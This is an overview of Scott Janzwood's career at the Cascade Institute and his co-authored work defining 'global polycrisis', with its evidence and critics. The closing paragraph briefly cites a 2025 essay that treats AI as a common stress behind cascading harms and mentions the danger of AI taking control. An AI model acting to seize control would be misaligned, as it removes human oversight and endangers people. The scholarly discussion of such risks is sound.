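Janzwood is also a research manager for Accelerating Community Energy Transformation (ACET), an initiative at the University of Victoria. He works on scale-up and acceleration, and the university says he leads and supports projects that speed up energy innovation. The job overlaps with his work at the institute, which contributes its expertise in complex systems to ACET. Homer-Dixon is an ACET research lead, and ACET helps pay for a communications post in the institute's geothermal office. The university gives no date for Janzwood's appointment.

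According to WICI's profile of him, he is also an adjunct professor at Royal Roads and an external affiliate researcher at WICI, where he was a student member in 2020. McGill University lists him among the visiting professors and scholars of its Max Bell School of Public Policy but gives no dates for his visit. His profile there gives his job as Research Director of the Cascade Institute, so the listing dates from his time in that post.

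The institute lists Janzwood as based in Montreal, while Homer-Dixon works in Victoria. It has staff in several provinces and lets some of them work remotely.

### Was he Acting Director?

According to WICI's profile, Janzwood "is currently the Research Director (and subsequently Acting Director)" of the Cascade Institute. The wording is confusing because "currently" suggests that he is still Research Director, while "subsequently" suggests that he later became Acting Director. The profile is undated, and there seems to be no public announcement of an acting appointment.

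The institute lists Janzwood as Research Director and Homer-Dixon as Founder and Executive Director in both its staff list and its media kit, and mentions no acting director in either. The 2022 geothermal report and an undated ACET profile both give Homer-Dixon's title as "Founder and Director".

Research Director is the much better supported title, because the institute is the best authority on its own staff and its current pages agree with each other. WICI may still be right that Janzwood was Acting Director for a time, perhaps while Homer-Dixon was away, since a short appointment could easily be missing from pages that the institute later updated.

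## Joint research on polycrisis, and the place of AI in it

A global polycrisis is a set of causally entangled crises in several global systems that together do great harm. For example, a war can raise the price of grain, and the resulting hunger can bring down a government far from the fighting. Janzwood wrote all of his known publications on the subject with co-authors.

The word "polycrisis" is older than the Cascade Institute. *What Is a Global Polycrisis?* (Janzwood and Homer-Dixon, 2022) traces it to a 1999 book by the French theorist Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, used it in 2018 for the European Union's overlapping troubles.

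### The first two papers

Janzwood's earliest paper on the subject is dated December 16, 2021, and went online in March 2022. *A Call for An International Research Program* (Homer-Dixon, Renn et al., 2022) argues that scientists know a lot about individual global risks but little about the causal links between them, and proposes a worldwide consortium of research groups. Janzwood, the contact author, wrote it with Homer-Dixon, Renn, and Johan Rockström and Jonathan Donges of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. According to the Research Institute for Sustainability, they also want to find interventions that could start "virtuous" cascades of risk reduction.

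The discussion paper *What Is a Global Polycrisis?* followed on April 27, 2022. Janzwood is the first of its two authors, so it is probably the best guide to his own thinking about the concept. The paper lists him as Research Director, so he held that post within a year of defending his thesis.

Janzwood and Homer-Dixon start from systemic risk, a threat that begins in one system and spreads to others. In their example, a drought in one region causes food shortages in another, which lead to unrest and violence. A second systemic risk, rivalry between great powers, may lead a foreign government to interfere in elections there. Together, these risks could bring an authoritarian government to power, and the resulting instability could worsen the food crisis.

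They require at least three interacting systemic risks for a polycrisis, because the number of possible combinations "explodes" at that point. With *n* risks, the number of groups of two or more is:

2ⁿ − n − 1

This gives one group for two risks, four for three, 11 for four and 1,013 for ten. The number grows very fast, but nothing special happens at three, so the cut-off seems to be a convention.

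The paper also connects polycrisis to the subject of Janzwood's thesis. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon use "global catastrophic risk" for a catastrophe that starts in a single system, such as an asteroid impact. A global polycrisis would do as much harm but start in three or more systems. It would also involve deep uncertainty, as systemic risks do.

They add one property of their own, synchronization, and compare it to metronomes on a sliding platform. Each metronome moves the platform slightly, which moves the others, until they all tick together. They argue that hidden connections could similarly make several risks turn into crises at about the same time. The comparison shows how a shared connection can align separate things, but crises do not occur at regular intervals as a metronome's ticks do.

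### How the definition changed

Michael Lawrence, a fellow at the institute, is the first author of a later version, *What is a global polycrisis?* (Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon). The journal *Global Sustainability* published a fuller account, *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues), on January 17, 2024, seven months after the preprint. The article cites the 2022 paper by Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon for its definition, so the main change came within months of the first version.

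| Source | What a global polycrisis is | How much harm it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Homer-Dixon and colleagues, December 2021 | A single "macro-crisis" of connected, runaway failures in natural and social systems | Irreversible damage to humanity's prospects |
| Janzwood and Homer-Dixon, April 2022 | Three or more interacting systemic risks that could cause such failures | Irreversible and catastrophic damage to humanity's prospects |
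| Lawrence and colleagues, January 2024 | Causally entangled crises in multiple global systems | Significant damage to humanity's prospects |
| Cascade Institute website, 2026 | Causally entangled crises in multiple global systems | "Major human harm" |

The first version is unclear about whether a polycrisis is a danger or an event. It defines a global polycrisis as a combination of risks, which can exist before anything goes wrong, but then describes what one would be like "should it occur". Lawrence and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by requiring actual crises.

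The 2024 article also requires much less harm than the April 2022 standard. The oil shocks of the 1970s would not have met the earlier standard, because the world recovered from them. The 2024 article counts them as an earlier polycrisis, though it accepts that some people may not consider them truly global. The lower standard also makes it easier to argue, as the article does, that the world is in a polycrisis now. The article calls its threshold "somewhat ambiguous" and leaves it for later researchers to refine.

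Janzwood's part in the article was fairly small. According to its statement of contributions, Lawrence and Homer-Dixon developed the framework and wrote the text, all the co-authors gave input, and Janzwood edited the text.

### How crises start and spread

Lawrence and colleagues begin with a crisis in a single system. Slow stresses build up over years and weaken whatever keeps the system stable. A fast trigger event then pushes the system out of its usual state, and a crisis follows if the instability suddenly harms many people. They picture the system as a ball in a basin. Stresses make the basin shallower, so a push that once did little can now knock the ball out.

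Their example is the financial crisis of 2008–09:

1. **Stresses.** Banks around the world traded opaque investments based on overvalued housing. Large institutions owned so many of the same investments that losses at one could hurt the others.
2. **Trigger.** The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.
3. **Crisis.** A cascade of defaults began.
4. **New equilibrium.** Central banks rescued major banks, cut interest rates and put huge sums into the economy. The economy settled into weak demand, low growth and very low interest rates, which lasted until the COVID-19 pandemic.

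In the last step, the ball can settle in a worse basin, so a crisis can end without a recovery. Lawrence and colleagues give slavery as an example of a system that caused immense suffering because it was stable.

The financial crisis also became entangled with trouble in other systems. Oil supplies were tight and food production was already under long-term stress, and the combination led to bankruptcies, higher food prices and political unrest in many countries. To explain how such trouble spreads, the authors borrow three kinds of connection from a 2018 study of ecosystems by Rocha and colleagues:

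- **Common stresses** weaken several systems at once. An aging population puts more demand on hospitals and also leaves the economy with fewer workers.
- **Domino effects** carry a crisis from one system to another. During the pandemic, governments spent heavily to support their economies, and Lawrence and colleagues argue that this triggered inflation.
- **Feedbacks** run in both directions. A pandemic can overwhelm hospitals, which then treat and contain the disease less well, so the pandemic gets worse.

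They add common triggers, which are single events that start crises in several systems. For instance, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed disrupted both energy and food supplies.

Lawrence and colleagues worry most about feedbacks. In one loop, economic turmoil helps a populist leader win power. The leader cuts economic ties with other countries, which deepens the turmoil, and then gains more support by blaming foreigners for it. They say this has happened in seven countries in the past decade, including Venezuela, Turkey and Sri Lanka. They then extend the loop into the future, where nationalist governments cooperate less on climate change, extreme weather drives more people to migrate, and migration strengthens nationalism.

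Based on this model, Lawrence and colleagues advise governments to put buffers between systems, such as protection against harvests failing in several major farming regions at once, and to value resilience alongside efficiency. This costs money, since a country that stores grain for a bad year must also pay for storage in the good years. The article does not estimate how much resilience is worth paying for.

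### How strong the evidence is

The article presents a theoretical framework and illustrates it with cases, but does not test it. The authors chose the cases and labelled the stresses and triggers after the events had happened. In 2007, many people could have listed the stresses on the banking system without knowing whether a crisis would follow.

The hardest thing to show is that crises now coincide because they are connected, and not by bad luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the eight global systems in the article has a crisis in one year out of ten and that no system affects another. The probabilities of zero, one and two crises in a given year are 43.0%, 38.3% and 14.9%. The probability of three or more is:

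100% − 43.0% − 38.3% − 14.9% = 3.8%

Chance alone would then produce about two such years in half a century. Lawrence and colleagues count three polycrises in roughly that period, including the present one, so the count alone is weak evidence and their case depends on tracing the causal links.

Some links are easy to trace, such as the one from the invasion of Ukraine to energy prices. Others are forecasts, and the authors call some of the predicted outcomes "somewhat speculative". They consider today's crises "certainly interconnected, although exactly how remains unclear". They criticize the World Economic Forum's maps of global risks for showing correlations rather than causes, and for relying on surveys of business leaders and experts. Their own maps have causal arrows, but they do not measure how strong each link is in the article. They call better measures a priority for the field.

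### Polycrisis.org and the Roadmap

Janzwood has also helped organize the field. He and his colleague Megan Shipman wrote the announcement of Polycrisis.org, a website for people who study or respond to connected crises. The site has a library, an introductory course, a map of the community and a list of events. It probably opened in September 2023, since Royal Roads University's *Peering into polycrisis* puts its first anniversary in September, apparently of 2024.

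Janzwood is the third of nine authors on the *Polycrisis Research and Action Roadmap* (Lawrence, Shipman et al., 2024), a plan for the field dated August 16, 2024. The roadmap draws on a broad consultation with people already working on polycrisis. Researchers from two institutes in Potsdam and from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge also took part in the project.

The authors' summary, *Roadmap Identifies Gaps, Opportunities, and Priorities for Polycrisis Research and Action* (Research Institute for Sustainability, 2024), acknowledges that the term still has no agreed definition. Researchers disagree about whether to study crises or risks, and about how strongly crises must interact to count as a polycrisis. The institute's own definition had changed on both points since 2021. The summary also says that the field has a "negativity problem", which limits its audience,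 and that it mostly leaves policymakers out of the research.

The institute is now building a Polycrisis Core Model, a tool for mapping connected systems and exploring how the world might look in 2040. Janzwood's profile is on the project's page, but his role in it is unclear.

### Critics of the concept

Much of the criticism came after the World Economic Forum's January 2023 meeting in Davos, where "polycrisis" became a fashionable word. Gideon Rachman of the *Financial Times* asked whether it meant anything more than many bad things happening at once that could affect one another. The historian Niall Ferguson called polycrisis an "illusion" and said it was just "history happening".

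Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood replied the next month in *The Globe and Mail* with *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion*. They agreed that crises had converged before, as in the 1970s, but argued that today's risks are worsening faster and causing simultaneous crises more often. They pointed to a predicted 50% rise in the rate of warming and to a series of disease outbreaks from SARS in 2002 to COVID-19. Warming also makes new outbreaks more likely, so they expected extreme weather and pandemics to coincide more often.

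The reply is strongest on climate change, since people have never before altered the atmosphere so much. But Ferguson could accept this and still doubt that the links between crises are new. The list of outbreaks is weaker evidence because laboratories have also become better at detecting viruses. A better argument, from the 2024 article, is that the world is more connected. For example, air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, and container traffic through ports has more than tripled since 2000.

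Rachman's complaint is harder to answer. The 2024 definition excludes crises that merely happen at the same time, but it doesn't say how much entanglement or harm a polycrisis requires. Even the economic historian Adam Tooze, who did much to popularize the term, admits in *Polycrisis* that such abstract definitions risk "airy vapidity", though he thinks the risk is worth taking. He also quotes Janzwood and Homer-Dixon's 2022 definition and says their paper arose independently of his own writing.

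Others object that the concept hides the causes of the world's problems, especially capitalism. *The social pathology of polycrisis* makes the related complaint that researchers have paid too little attention to how people created the polycrisis. Lawrence and colleagues do discuss causes, and blame free-market policies for making the global economy more connected and more uniform. Tooze replies to Marxist critics that they would have to explain why China, under Communist Party rule, has become the main driver of recent changes to the planet.

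Perhaps the most serious objection is that crises often lead to new solutions and more cooperation, as *Understanding polycrisis* (2025) reports. A gas shortage, for instance, hurts households but may also persuade a government to build wind farms sooner. Lawrence and colleagues accept that one crisis can sometimes dampen another, but they consider self-reinforcing crises the real danger. That is a good reason to study harmful feedbacks first, but the article does not examine whether they are more common than helpful ones.

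### What Janzwood has said about AI

Janzwood does not seem to have published a statement of his own about AI, though he may have discussed it in a talk or an interview. His profile in the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* gives "climate change, pandemics, and other emerging threats" as examples of the risks he studies. The other threats could include AI, but the profile does not mention it.

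Two of his joint papers mention AI briefly. In the April 2022 discussion paper, he and Homer-Dixon report that a network of funders lists "automation and AI" among the technological stressors in the polycrisis. The paper neither supports nor disputes this view.

The 2024 article goes a little further. It lists five global systems that are changing radically, including the information system, which it describes as "being revolutionized by artificial intelligence". It predicts "unclear but likely unprecedented implications" for employment, decision making and security, but does not develop the point. Janzwood was one of six authors and mainly edited the article, so the passage is weak evidence of what he thinks.

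Other people wrote the AI publications listed on the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis* page. Christopher Collins assessed how AI and data centres affect risks for Canadian financial institutions. He has also written about the rival American and Chinese plans for governing AI. With Matt Gerken, he wrote about higher taxes on technology companies to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. Edward Parson wrote a thought experiment about an AI agent called Max that runs an economy in place of markets. Janzwood may have overseen some of this work as Research Director, but that doesn't mean he shares its conclusions.

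*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), written outside the institute, gives AI a much larger role in a polycrisis. In this account, AI causes several harms, such as disinformation and a growing concentration of wealth and power, that worsen one another until they amount to a catastrophe. In the terms of the 2024 article, AI would be a stress common to several systems. The author argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve more study, alongside the danger of AI taking control.
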